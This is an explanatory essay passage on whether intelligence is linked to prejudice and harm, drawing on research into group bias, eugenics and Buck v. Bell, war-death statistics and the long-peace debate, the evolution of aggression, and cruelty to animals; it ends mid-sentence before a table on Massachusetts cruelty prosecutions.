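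That result suggests the boys were more like the students who cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because they benefited from it. But self-interest doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu (2014) pooled 212 results from experiments on cooperation and found that people favoured their own groups modestly on average, and more strongly when their payoffs depended on one another. Carl Falk, Steven Heine and Kosuke Takemura (2014) found the effect weaker in Japan than in North America.

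Favouring your own group is also different from wanting to hurt another one. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues (1992) asked people to divide exposure to an unpleasant noise instead of money, the usual favouritism largely disappeared. People seem more willing to deny strangers a benefit than to make them suffer, at least when the groups are arbitrary.

Fabian Paetzel and Rupert Sausgruber (2018) came closest to testing whether intelligence makes a difference. In meaningless groups, people who did badly on a task requiring mental effort strongly favoured their own group, while people who did well showed no such bias. When the researchers then grouped people by their performance on the task, the high performers strongly favoured one another and the low performers showed little bias. As in the American survey, whether clever people looked fair depended on the groups involved.

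### Wanting some groups to rule others

People can want to keep a group in a lower position without disliking its members. A landowner may be fond of his servants and still think that people like them should have no vote. Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues (1994) designed a questionnaire to directly measure social dominance orientation, the degree to which a person favours some groups ranking above others. People score high if they agree, for example, that some groups are simply inferior.

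Pratto and colleagues found that high scorers were more likely to support wars fought for their country's dominance but less likely to support wars fought for humanitarian reasons, a pattern that a general taste for war wouldn't produce.

In a 2008 meta-analysis by Chris Sibley and John Duckitt, social dominance orientation had a correlation of 0.55 with prejudice. This corresponds to about 30% of the variation in prejudice, compared with just under 4% for cognitive ability. The comparison is a little unfair, because measures of social dominance orientation include views that are already close to prejudice, such as the belief that some groups are inferior, while cognitive tests don't measure attitudes towards groups at all.

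Lotte Thomsen, Eva Green and Sidanius (2008) devised a better test by asking people how they would treat immigrants who did or didn't adopt the local culture. Authoritarian people were more willing to persecute immigrants who kept their own ways, while people high in social dominance orientation were more willing to persecute those who tried to fit in. Discomfort with the unfamiliar can't explain the second result, since immigrants who assimilate become more familiar. They also become competitors for status, which someone who wants to keep other groups down would object to.

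Cognitive ability is linked mainly to the part of conservatism that concerns tradition and obedience, and only weakly, if at all, to wanting this kind of hierarchy. Where there is a link, people with higher ability tend to want hierarchy less. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* reports that people with lower ability were more likely to intend to vote for Donald Trump in 2016, and that researchers traced this partly to authoritarianism and social dominance orientation. High scorers are no keener than others on some groups ruling the rest, although they should be if intelligence supplied a motive to dominate.

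However, Brandt and Crawford report that the link between social dominance orientation and prejudice also reverses for some groups, with low scorers colder than high scorers towards those they see as right-wing.

### Reasoning towards the answer one wants

Intelligence could leave people's prejudices alone and still make them better at defending them. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people reason towards a conclusion that they want to reach. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave about 1,100 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed some of them these results for a skin cream:

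| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use it** | 107 | 21 |

Patients did better without the cream: 107 out of 128 (84%) improved without it, compared with 223 out of 298 (75%) with it. At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is the biggest number. Most people got the answer wrong, though the more numerate did much better than the rest.

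Other participants saw the same numbers with different labels. The rows were now cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. For some people the correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall under a ban, and for others the reverse. Numeracy now helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so highly numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed about the data more than less numerate ones did. Kahan and colleagues suggest that numerate people worked through the sums only when the obvious answer displeased them.

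Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) repeated this test in a large, representative American sample and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The claim that clever people are more prone to such reasoning is therefore doubtful, but the study doesn't show that cleverness protects against it.

Brandt and Crawford suspect that something similar happens with prejudice. Pacific Standard reports that they think brighter people may be better at justifying their prejudices to themselves. Their survey didn't test this, and a laboratory experiment could hardly reproduce the most serious cases, in which educated people build a justification together over many years and then act on it.

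### Carrie Buck and the intelligence test

American eugenics is one such case. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by controlling who had children, and from about 1910 they could use intelligence tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had published the first practical one in Paris in 1905, to find children who needed extra help at school. The psychologist Henry Goddard brought it to the United States and used it to identify the "feeble-minded", whose condition he believed was inherited. Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised the test in 1916 and predicted that it would help curtail "the reproduction of feeble-mindedness".

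Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York State, drafted a model law for compulsory sterilisation. Virginia passed a version of it in 1924. Albert Priddy, the superintendent of a state institution for people considered epileptic or feeble-minded, then looked for a patient whose case could establish in court that the law was constitutional.

He chose Carrie Buck, who was 18. Her foster parents had her committed after she became pregnant, and she later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother already lived in the institution. On Terman's test, Carrie had a mental age of nine, and her mother's was just under eight. To show that the defect was hereditary, the state also needed evidence about Carrie's daughter Vivian, who was about seven months old. A social worker testified that the baby had a look that was "not quite normal".

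Laughlin gave expert evidence without ever meeting Carrie. He wrote that her family belonged to a "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class". Carrie's lawyer called no witnesses. The legal historian Paul Lombardo showed in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (2008) that this lawyer had sat on the institution's board and was a friend of the opposing lawyer.

In 1927, the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in Buck v. Bell. (John Bell had succeeded Priddy, who had died.) Oliver Wendell Holmes, one of the most admired judges in American history, wrote the opinion, which concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". He reasoned that since the state could call on its best citizens to die in war, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of those who already drained its strength. He also thought that the principle that allowed the state to vaccinate people by force to protect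 the public was broad enough to cover sterilisation.

The argument is orderly, but it relied on facts that were wrong. Vivian went to school and made the honour roll before dying of an illness at eight. Lombardo, who met Carrie late in her life, found no sign that she was mentally disabled.

The genetics was doubtful too, even by the standards of the time. Suppose, as Goddard did, that feeble-mindedness came from a single recessive gene, so that only people with two copies were affected. If *q* is the gene's share of all copies in the population, then *q*² of people are affected. Sterilising every one of them in each generation before they have children reduces the gene's share after *n* generations to

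*qₙ* = *q₀* / (1 + *n* × *q₀*)

If 1% of people are affected at first, *q₀* is 0.1. Cutting this to 0.1% of people requires a *q* of about 0.032, which takes 22 generations, or more than 500 years. It takes this long because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, whom the law doesn't affect. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published this calculation in 1917, ten years before the ruling. Ronald Fisher, one of the ablest statisticians of the century and a committed eugenicist, replied in 1924 with more realistic assumptions under which sterilisation would work faster.

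American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws, about 8,000 of them in Virginia. Laughlin's model law also influenced the sterilisation law that Nazi Germany passed in 1933.

Intelligent people certainly helped make these sterilisations possible, because the process relied on psychologists for the test score put before a judge and on lawyers for the statute. It is less clear that reasoning created the wish to sterilise these women. Priddy was sterilising patients before any Virginia law allowed it, and a judge warned him to stop after one patient's family sued him. The 1924 law gave him legal protection to continue.

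## Did people become more destructive as their knowledge and technology grew?

Albert Priddy could sterilise his patients only because surgeons had learned, a few decades earlier, how to open an abdomen without usually killing the patient. New knowledge has made new kinds of harm possible many times in history, but whether people have become more destructive as they have learned more depends heavily on what one counts.

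One can count the share of people who die violently, the number who die, or the greatest harm that a single group is able to do. These can move in different directions. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, give estimates for the An Lushan rebellion, a civil war in eighth-century China, and for the Second World War:

| | An Lushan rebellion (755–763) | Second World War (1939–1945) |
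|---|---|---|
| **Deaths** | 13 million | 73 million |
| **World population** | 240 million | 2,307 million |
| **Share of the world's people who died** | 5.4% | 3.2% |

The number of deaths rose more than fivefold, while the share fell by about two fifths.

The death toll in the Chinese example is uncertain, though. It is based on a fall in the population that tax officials recorded, and some of that fall may only reflect a loss of officials to count people. Cirillo and Taleb warn that the true toll could be ten times lower. In that case the rebellion killed about 0.5% of the world's people, and the Second World War killed a larger share as well as a larger number. The war could also have killed the larger share within the range of estimates they list. Their lowest figure for the rebellion is 8 million (3.3%), and their highest for the war is 85 million (3.7%).

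The greatest harm one group can do has clearly increased. Large armies fought in the rebellion for eight years. In August 1945, one aircraft with a crew of 12 dropped a bomb on Hiroshima that killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of the year. Nine countries now hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads together. None has used one in war since Nagasaki, so people can have an enormous capacity to destroy even in years when they kill few people.

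### Bones, villages and court records

People killed each other long before they had much technology. *Lethal Interpersonal Violence in the Middle Pleistocene* (Sala, Arsuaga and colleagues, 2015) describes the skull of a young adult who lived in northern Spain about 430,000 years ago. The forehead has two fractures of almost the same shape but at different angles, so somebody probably struck this person twice with the same object. Either blow could have been fatal, and the second suggests that the attacker meant to kill.

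*A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* (Alt, Tejedor Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes nine victims from around 5300 BCE, four of them children. Their attackers shot adults in the head with arrows and beat both adults and children. The attackers may have been hunter-gatherers defending their territory or other farmers who wanted the summer pasture, and hatred of outsiders may have played a part.

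These cases count against the idea that technology spoiled a peaceful past, but they can't tell us how common killing was. An arrow through the stomach may leave no mark on bone, and a massacre attracts more attention than an ordinary cemetery. (José María Gómez and colleagues, working from comparisons with other mammals, put killings at about 2% of deaths among the earliest humans.)

Anthropologists have better figures for small-scale societies that they or others observed. In *Killer species*, Richard Wrangham (2004) reports war death rates that he and Michael Wilson assembled for 32 politically independent peoples. War killed an average of 165 per 100,000 people a year in the 12 hunter-gatherer societies and 595 in the 20 farming societies. Germany, Russia and Japan each had less than half the hunter-gatherer rate over the twentieth century, even with the world wars included.

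The rate did not rise steadily with technology. It was higher among farmers than among hunter-gatherers, but lower in industrial states than among farmers. It also varied widely between peoples with fairly simple tools. The Semai of Malaysia were relatively peaceful, while war accounted for at least 28% of men's deaths among the Dani of New Guinea.

These rates are unstable because they come from small populations. In a community of 500, a rate of 165 per 100,000 means less than one death a year, so a single ambush can multiply the rate. Wrangham also doesn't conclude that modern people are gentler. Where there is no state, every man is a warrior, while a state sends an army to fight for everyone else.

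The evidence on murder is firmer. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003) collected estimates from European courts and coroners. In England, the homicide rate fell from about 20 a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Medieval population figures are rough, and modern surgeons save many people who would once have died of a stab wound. But most of the English decline came before 1800, when surgeons could do little for such wounds.

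### Pinker's case for a long decline

The psychologist Steven Pinker collected evidence of this kind in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He argued that violence has declined over thousands of years, with many reversals. He argued that this happened because states punish private revenge, trade makes other people worth more alive than dead, women have gained influence, and reading and travel have helped people imagine the lives of strangers.

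Pinker also gave some of the credit to reasoning. The political scientist James Flynn had shown that average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points a decade in many industrial countries during the twentieth century, with large gains on abstract questions. People in 1900 might have said that what dogs and rabbits have in common is that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, while their great-grandchildren would say that both are mammals. Pinker thinks the same habit of abstraction helps people step outside their own position and extend moral concern to others. Flynn recalled asking his father, who was born in 1885 and had some racial prejudices, how he would feel if he woke up black. His father called it the dumbest thing Flynn had ever said, because nobody had ever woken up black.

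If Pinker is right, intelligence weakens the wish to harm. Studies of individuals fit this, since people with higher test scores expressed slightly less prejudice, with a correlation of −0.19. But the effect seems too small to explain most of the historical change in attitudes. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Test scores rising at Flynn's rate would have gained 19 points over those 63 years, or about 1.3 standard deviations. Multiplying by 0.19 gives an expected shift in attitudes of about 0.24 standard deviations, which is 7% of the actual shift.

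This calculation may be unfair to Pinker. It assumes that a correlation between individuals also holds between periods, and it ignores the possibility that a few good arguments changed the norms for everyone, including people who never followed them. The timing, however, also fits his argument poorly. Scores were already rising in the decades of the two world wars, and campaigns against torture and the slave trade grew in the eighteenth century, before any test could show that reasoning was improving.

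### Has war declined?

Pinker's statistical critics have concentrated on war, especially the "long peace", the scarcity of very large wars since 1945. This scarcity is hard to assess because wars differ so much in size. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

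Such sizes roughly follow a power law. Above a certain threshold, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is

P(size ≥ *x*) ∝ *x*^−(α − 1)

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) estimates that the deadliness of wars follows a power law with an exponent, α, of 1.53. Wars that kill at least 10,000 people are then about 30% (10^−0.53) as likely as wars that kill at least 1,000, and the same ratio holds for each further tenfold increase, so enormous wars are rare but never negligible. Clauset asks readers to imagine that people's heights followed a power law with today's average. About 180 million Americans would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could walk past short people for hours without meeting a giant, and a long period without an enormous war likewise doesn't show that such wars have ended.

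Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether the long peace might be a run of this kind, and he describes the test in a 2019 chapter. He counted a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the deadliest quarter. A large war began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset then simulated alternative histories, keeping the starting dates of all 95 wars but giving each a size drawn at random from the real ones, so that every war had the same chance of being large. The chance of getting a stretch at least as peaceful as the one since 1940 was 62%.

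He calculated that the long peace would have to last about another 100 years before anyone could tell from the numbers alone that it wasn't luck. If the risk of war is constant, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in any given century.

Clauset's test doesn't show that the risk of large wars is constant. If it takes another century to confirm that they have become half as frequent, the test couldn't yet confirm a real halving in 1945. Clauset accepts this, and says only that any change can't have been dramatic. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he adds that a model with information about who fought whom, where and why might confirm a change sooner.

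Cirillo and Taleb studied a much longer period, using 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. They found no trend in large wars over the past 500 years, for which the records are better. They also note that historians group long series of wars under names like "the Mongol invasions", which makes old wars look bigger than they were. Because the worst wars are so rare, the average death toll of past wars is probably lower than the true average, which they estimate is at least 1.5 times as high.

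In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller examined how often states started conflicts when they had the opportunity and how far their wars escalated. He found no long-term decline in either, although states did start conflicts less often after the Cold War ended.

Pinker had discussed power laws in his book and did not claim that another world war was impossible. These critics also say little about murder, torture or slavery, which make up much of his case.

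### The effect of population size

A different objection is that a society can lose a larger share of its people in war without being more violent. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt (2017) compared chimpanzee communities, small-scale human societies and countries that fought in the world wars. Larger populations lost more members, but a smaller share of the total. Falk and Hildebolt concluded that people in small societies are more vulnerable, but not more violent, than people in states.

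To see how this works, suppose that war deaths *D* grow with population *P* as

*D* = *k* × *P*^0.75

If war deaths grow with population raised to the power of 0.75, a country with 10,000 times as many people as a village has 1,000 times as many war deaths. The share of its people who die is then a tenth of the village's, even if they are just as willing to kill. The exponent of 0.75 is only an illustration, but any exponent between 0 and 1 makes the share fall as the population grows. One practical reason to expect such an exponent is that a village of 100 can send 25 people to a fight, but a country of 100 million can't field and feed 25 million soldiers.

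Oka, Kissel and colleagues, in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, argue that the same scaling applies to past and present societies, however they are organised. After allowing for scale, they found no difference in how many people take part in war between small-scale societies in conflict and states that are fighting or preparing to fight, as Kissel explains in *War, what is it good for?*

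Pinker told Scientific American (*Steven Pinker*) that Falk and Hildebolt had misdescribed their data, which he thought showed total deaths in the First World War falling as population rose. He also suspects that many anthropologists believe in the noble savage. Falk acknowledged that she did the study partly because small-scale societies had been portrayed as more violent, but she and Hildebolt deny that this affected the result.

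The two sides are partly answering different questions. The share of people who die violently is the right figure for someone choosing where to be born, whether it is low because people are kind or because they live far from the fighting. But it is a misleading measure of whether people have become less willing to kill, unless it accounts for population size. Clauset makes the related point that dividing by the world's population amounts to assuming that a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled.

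Researchers still disagree about whether war has declined. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards using one method, but none in the untransformed war sizes. *Pi-Change* (2026) supports the long peace using a new way of finding breaks in a series, although the analysis assumed from the start that 1914 and 1939 were likely breaks. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) analyses battle deaths together with how often books use the word "anti-war", which requires the strong assumption that both changed at the same time for the same underlying reason. In 2025, Clauset and colleagues still described claims of a lasting decline as controversial. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

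None of these researchers found that war has become steadily deadlier relative to population as knowledge has grown. They disagree about whether the risk has fallen or stayed the same.

### Knowledge and inborn intelligence

Even a clear trend would be weak evidence about the effects of being born more intelligent. Human braincases have not grown in the last 10,000 years and may have shrunk slightly. A baby from eighth-century China, brought up in twentieth-century America, could presumably have learned to fly a bomber. Intelligence test scores did rise in the twentieth century, but far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Researchers usually credit schooling, nutrition and daily life that demands more abstract thinking.

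History therefore comes close to an experiment in which inborn ability stays the same while knowledge grows. It clearly shows that knowledge gives people the means to do more harm. But it is poor evidence about whether intelligence makes people want to do harm, because laws, states, religions and trade changed along with knowledge, and any of them could have changed what people wanted.

The evidence on the means of destruction supports part of Gregg's argument that understanding causes led us to weapons of mass destruction. He starts with an experiment in which crows became nervous when a stick poked out of a hole in a wall, unless they had first seen a person go behind the wall. The crows seem to infer a cause they can't see. Gregg points out that most animals manage without this ability. For example, a dog that hides from thunder is just as safe if it doesn't know that lightning causes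 it. He suspects that crows would have a technological crisis of their own if they evolved to reason about causes as deeply as we do.

Nobody could have made a nuclear weapon by trial and error. Physicists first had to understand that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus and that the nucleus then releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb less than seven years later.

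But causal reasoning has also prevented many deaths. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, more than three times as many as the two world wars together, before vaccination ended it in the 1970s. So far, the knowledge that Gregg calls a liability has saved far more people than it has killed. A large nuclear war could reverse that within days, so his worry is reasonable as a claim about risk, but no evidence supports it as a prediction about crows.

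### Conquest and slavery

People have used advantages in knowledge to conquer others. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, and killed thousands of his followers without losing a single Spaniard. Steel, horses and guns made this possible, as did news of how Hernán Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler a decade earlier. The Spanish were also lucky that an epidemic, probably smallpox, had reached the Incas first and that Atahualpa had only just won a civil war. These factors can explain the outcome without any difference in intelligence between Spaniards and Incas.

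Pizarro and his men came for gold, a motive their advantage doesn't explain. They took about six tonnes of it as ransom for Atahualpa, then killed him anyway. They also claimed a right to it. From 1513, Spanish conquerors carried a document to read aloud to the people they were about to attack, usually in a language the listeners didn't know. It ordered the listeners to submit to the Church and the Crown, and stated that any deaths following a refusal would be their own fault.

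Educated Spaniards disagreed about this theory, with formidable reasoners on both sides. At Valladolid in 1550, the scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle to argue that the Indians were natural slaves. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar who had once held Indians as forced labourers, replied that they were fully rational and that the wars against them were unjust.

In the Atlantic slave trade, military advantage mattered less than it had in Peru. Slave ships carried about 12.5 million people from Africa, nearly 2 million of whom died at sea. For most of the trade's history, disease and African armies kept Europeans close to the coast, where they bought captives from African rulers and merchants. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that planters turned to slavery because it was profitable, and that racism developed afterwards to justify it. David Eltis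 (2000) objected that profit can't be the whole explanation, because shipping European convicts and prisoners as slaves would have been cheaper, but Europeans were unwilling to enslave other Europeans. If he is right, planters wanted slaves for profit, but ideology explains why they enslaved Africans rather than Europeans.

Technology could also make slavery worse without anybody becoming crueller. In 1793, Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from its seeds many times faster than people could by hand. Cotton became hugely profitable, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Britain, the leading industrial power, banned its slave trade in 1807 and sent warships to intercept other countries' slave ships, but mills in Lancashire kept buying slave-grown American cotton.

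### Calm people who plan to kill

Pizarro's men hid around the square at Cajamarca and waited hours for a signal. This was proactive aggression, which is planned, unlike reactive aggression, which is impulsive, such as throwing a punch in a tavern. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) argues that humans have evolved to be unusually low in reactive aggression. Within their own groups, people fight physically between a hundred and a thousand times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do. But humans are very good at proactive aggression, and war consists largely of it.

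Wrangham compares humans with domesticated animals. When breeders selected silver foxes and mink only for tameness, the animals also changed in appearance. Domesticated mammals tend to have smaller bodies, shorter faces and smaller teeth than their wild ancestors, and their males and females differ less. Fossils of our species show similar changes, beginning with skulls from Morocco that are about 315,000 years old. Since nobody was breeding humans, he calls this self-domestication.

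In most primates that live in groups with several adults of each sex, the best fighter becomes the alpha male and fathers the largest share of the young, so a violent temper helps a male reproduce. Wrangham argues that language ended this advantage in humans. Once weaker men could talk in private, they could agree on whom to kill and when, and then do it together at little risk to themselves. As a result, he argues, men who tried to rule by force left fewer descendants. Some hunter-gatherers have killed would-be despots in this way in recent times, when mockery and other mild measures failed.

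On this account, intelligence gave people a safe way to kill, and the killings then made later generations calmer. According to *Honor in the Wild*, Wrangham's broader view is that self-control reduced reactive aggression but increased our capacity for proactive aggression. In his 2019 paper, he more cautiously says that nobody knows how docility and proactive aggression are related.

Wrangham reviews eight rival explanations, including women choosing gentler partners and larger brains bringing better self-control. He rejects most of them as the main cause because they don't explain what stopped a violent man from taking what he wanted. Weapons would have made it safer to kill such a man, but they probably appeared too early to explain a change that only our species went through. His own explanation also has weaknesses, and he admits the main ones. Nobody knows when language became good enough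 for a conspiracy, and the practices that researchers might have used to test the idea have died out. One supposed sign of domestication, a smaller braincase, appeared only near the end of the last ice age, hundreds of thousands of years after the others. Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2020) question the fox evidence because the animals came from fur farms where people had been breeding foxes for decades before the experiment began.

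Some psychologists doubt that aggression divides into two distinct kinds. *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that the same person can show both kinds, and *Maladaptive Aggression* notes that a single act may not fit either. A man who spends a month planning to kill someone who humiliated him, for example, is both responding to a provocation and carrying out a plan. According to Wrangham's theory, evolution reduced one kind of aggression while leaving the other largely intact, which is harder to believe if revenge depends on both.

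## Who is deliberately cruel to animals?

A man who wants his enemy to suffer must understand that other people can suffer, so cruelty requires at least some intelligence. Compassion does too, because a nurse who comforts a frightened patient has to work out what the patient is feeling. Psychologists call this ability a theory of mind. Since both the cruel man and the nurse need it, it can't explain why one hurts people and the other helps them.

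Much of what people call cruelty to animals isn't intended to make them suffer. In South Africa, two researchers examined 1,863 cases that animal welfare societies had handled in one year, and more than 80% involved neglect. A man who forgets to give his dog water does serious harm, but he isn't cruel in the sense used here, because he doesn't mean the dog to suffer.

### Did the enjoyment of cruelty come from hunting?

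In *Cruelty's rewards* (2006), the South African psychologist Victor Nell proposed that people can enjoy cruelty because their ancestors were predators. Hunting is hard, he argued. Chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, hunt in parties of up to 20, typically for a baby monkey weighing about a kilogram. An animal that felt rewarded only when it ate might give up, so evolution should favour predators that find the chase and the kill rewarding in themselves.

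Nell's best evidence comes from electrically stimulating animals' brains. At some sites, the current makes an animal stalk and bite, and animals will work to stimulate these sites themselves. At other sites, it produces rage, and most animals soon learn to switch the current off. Predators therefore seem to find hunting pleasant and anger unpleasant.

The prey's struggles, cries and blood regularly come just before a meal. Nell argues that predators came to find them rewarding by association, as a dog can with a bell it hears before every feed. In his theory, human hunters inherited this response, and intelligence gave people new uses for it. By about 1.5 million years ago, he thinks, the extinct human species *Homo erectus* could communicate well enough to use pain to punish and frighten others. He suggests that men who did this skilfully gained power, and with it more chances to have children.

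The journal published about two dozen replies, many of them critical. The psychologist Albert Bandura pointed to experiments that varied how much pain a victim showed. People usually became less aggressive when they saw signs of pain, and they did more harm when they couldn't see or hear the victim. These results are a serious problem for Nell, because if a victim's cry of pain is a reward, it should encourage the attacker.

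Richard Schuster raised a problem with the learning process. In the laboratory, a signal for food usually loses its appeal quickly once food stops following it. Most people today have never eaten an animal they just heard scream, so they should have no reason to enjoy the sound.

Other critics thought that cruelty had more to do with rivalry than with food. Michael Potegal noted that cruel people rarely eat their victims, whereas animals of all kinds, including plant-eaters, fight their own species for rank and mates. Some animals seem to enjoy fighting, since mice will press a bar for the chance of a fight they can win. Katy Tapper suggested that children could learn to enjoy cruelty without having evolved to. If Peter keeps hitting John to get his toys, Peter may come to enjoy seeing John cry because it has so often meant getting a toy.

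Nell accepted that predation wasn't the only source of cruelty and that aggression within a species had probably contributed. He still held that everyone has the capacity for cruelty. His evidence was largely historical atrocities, which can't show how common the capacity is. Boris Kotchoubey asked how many rulers had tortured their senators, as Caligula did, and how many had not.

### Can other animals be cruel?

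A cat that plays with a mouse may only be enjoying a difficult game, even though it looks cruel. The psychiatrist George Ainslie pointed out that a cat presumably doesn't imagine what the mouse is feeling, so it can't be trying to make the mouse feel worse.

It is harder to tell whether chimpanzees are deliberately cruel. Nell described an attack in Uganda's Kibale forest in 2000, in which nine males held down a male from another group, tore out his windpipe and ripped off his testicles. They came back the next day and beat the body. Nell doubted that even these chimpanzees meant their victim to suffer, and called the attack extreme aggression instead. The sociologist Pierre van den Berghe thought it unwise to rule out cruelty in apes or killer whales, because so many claims about what only humans can do have turned out to be false.

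Later experiments have made Nell's position harder to defend. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016) showed apes a film in which a person had a false belief about where an object was, and the apes looked towards the place where he would search for it. Apes may therefore understand more about other minds than Nell assumed, although predicting where someone will look does not show that they know when he is in pain.

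Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello (2007) came closer to testing the wish to harm. They let chimpanzees pull a rope that made another chimpanzee's food fall out of reach. The chimpanzees often pulled it when the other chimpanzee had stolen the food from them, but much less often when an experimenter had taken the food from them and given it to the other chimpanzee. This looks more like retaliation than a wish to make others worse off.

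To show that an animal is cruel, researchers would need to find it choosing a more painful way of getting something over an easier, less painful one because of the pain it causes the victim. Researchers have shown this only in humans.

### The people who hurt animals

In a survey of 43,093 American adults, only 1.8% said they had ever hurt an animal or been cruel to one on purpose (Vaughn et al., 2009). These people were more likely than the others to be men and to have a low income and little education, and they reported more of every other kind of antisocial behaviour the survey covered.

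The share of people who report cruelty to animals depends heavily on the question they are asked. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* cites a survey of college students in which 55% said they had intentionally harmed or killed at least one animal. A student who once shot a pigeon might say yes to that question but deny ever having been cruel.

The difference in cruelty between men and women is much larger than any difference by education or income. The psychologist Harold Herzog and the sociologist Arnold Arluke cite a count of convictions reported in the media, in which men outnumbered women by 38 to 1 for beating animals and by 20 to 1 for torturing or mutilating them. Intelligence can't explain this gap, because men and women have about the same average intelligence.

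Offenders also tend to be young. In a study of people prosecuted for cruelty in Massachusetts, more than half were under 30. Arluke interviewed people about hurting animals in childhood. Some described it as a kind of forbidden play, and some saw it as practice for hunting. At cockfights in the Appalachians, Herzog watched boys stage their own fights with discarded roosters while their fathers' birds fought in the main pit.

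Lack of empathy also seems to matter. Mark Dadds and colleagues (2006) studied 131 children aged 6 to 13 and found that both boys and girls were more often cruel to animals if they were callous and unemotional. They found no link between family conflict and cruelty. Among adults, Phillip Kavanagh and colleagues (2013) found that people with more psychopathic traits were more likely to have tortured an animal or killed one for no good reason. Psychopathic traits are only weakly linked to lower intelligence.

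Cruelty to animals is much more common in homes where people are violent to each other. According to *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework*, between 26% and 79% of women with violent partners, depending on the study, said that the man had hurt or killed a pet. Most of these studies had no comparison group, so they can't show whether such figures are unusual. An Australian study by Anne Volant and colleagues (2008) did have one. Of 102 women who had used family violence services, 53% said that their partner had hurt or killed a pet, compared with none of the 102 women in the comparison group.

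*Conceptualising Animal Abuse* also reports that some of these men hurt the pet to control the woman. A man who kills his wife's dog for this reason may not care what the dog feels, but he understands how much his wife loves it. That understanding requires a theory of mind, but not unusual intelligence.

Children see much of this violence. *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity* grouped 1,072 American adults by their childhood experiences. The best-fitting model had three groups: people with little adversity (30%), people who had experienced violence or abuse between people (35%), and people who had experienced such violence and also seen cruelty to animals (36%). No group had seen cruelty to animals but little other violence. However, the study covered people who had seen cruelty, not people who had committed it. Andrew Rowan, of the Humane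 Society of the United States, notes that only a minority of abused children become abusers, and that some become unusually caring adults.

None of these studies of people who hurt animals measured their intelligence. Vaughn's survey recorded education, but how long someone stays at school also depends on money, family and behaviour, so it can't replace an intelligence test. The closest evidence is about cruelty in general. Anthony Ruocco and Steven Platek report that, among 161 patients with head injuries, those with more sadistic traits did worse on tests of language and of executive function, which includes planning and self-control. These patients had all been sent for assessment after an injury, so the finding may not hold for other people. Nobody knows whether people who torment animals are more or less intelligent than average.

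### Do cruel children become violent adults?

In 1751, the artist William Hogarth published *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, a set of prints about Tom Nero, who tortures a dog as a boy, beats a horse as a young man, and then murders his lover. He is hanged, and his body is dissected. Randall Lockwood of the Humane Society and Frank Ascione collected nearly fifty works from the past two centuries that link animal cruelty with crime or violence.

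The modern version comes largely from the psychiatrist John Macdonald, who studied 100 patients in the early 1960s. According to *Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?*, he found that the most sadistic of them had often wet the bed, set fires and been cruel to animals as children, and concluded that these three habits together could predict murder. But his patients had threatened to kill people, which is not the same as killing them. Charlotte Parfitt and Emma Alleyne (2020) reviewed the later research and found little support for using the three habits to predict violence. They thought the habits were more likely signs of trouble at home.

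Cases of famous killers make the connection between animal cruelty and violence against people look stronger than it is. *Animal Abuse and Youth Violence* (Ascione, 2001) cites a study of nine American school shootings in which 5 of the 11 attackers had allegedly abused animals. But by the loosest definition, more than half of college students have harmed or killed an animal. To judge the connection, we would need to know how many other boys had done what these five allegedly did, which we can't learn by studying only killers.

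Arluke, Jack Levin and colleagues (1999) made a better comparison. They took 153 people whom the authorities in Massachusetts had prosecuted for cruelty to animals, matched each with a neighbour of the same sex and a similar age, and looked up everyone's criminal records:

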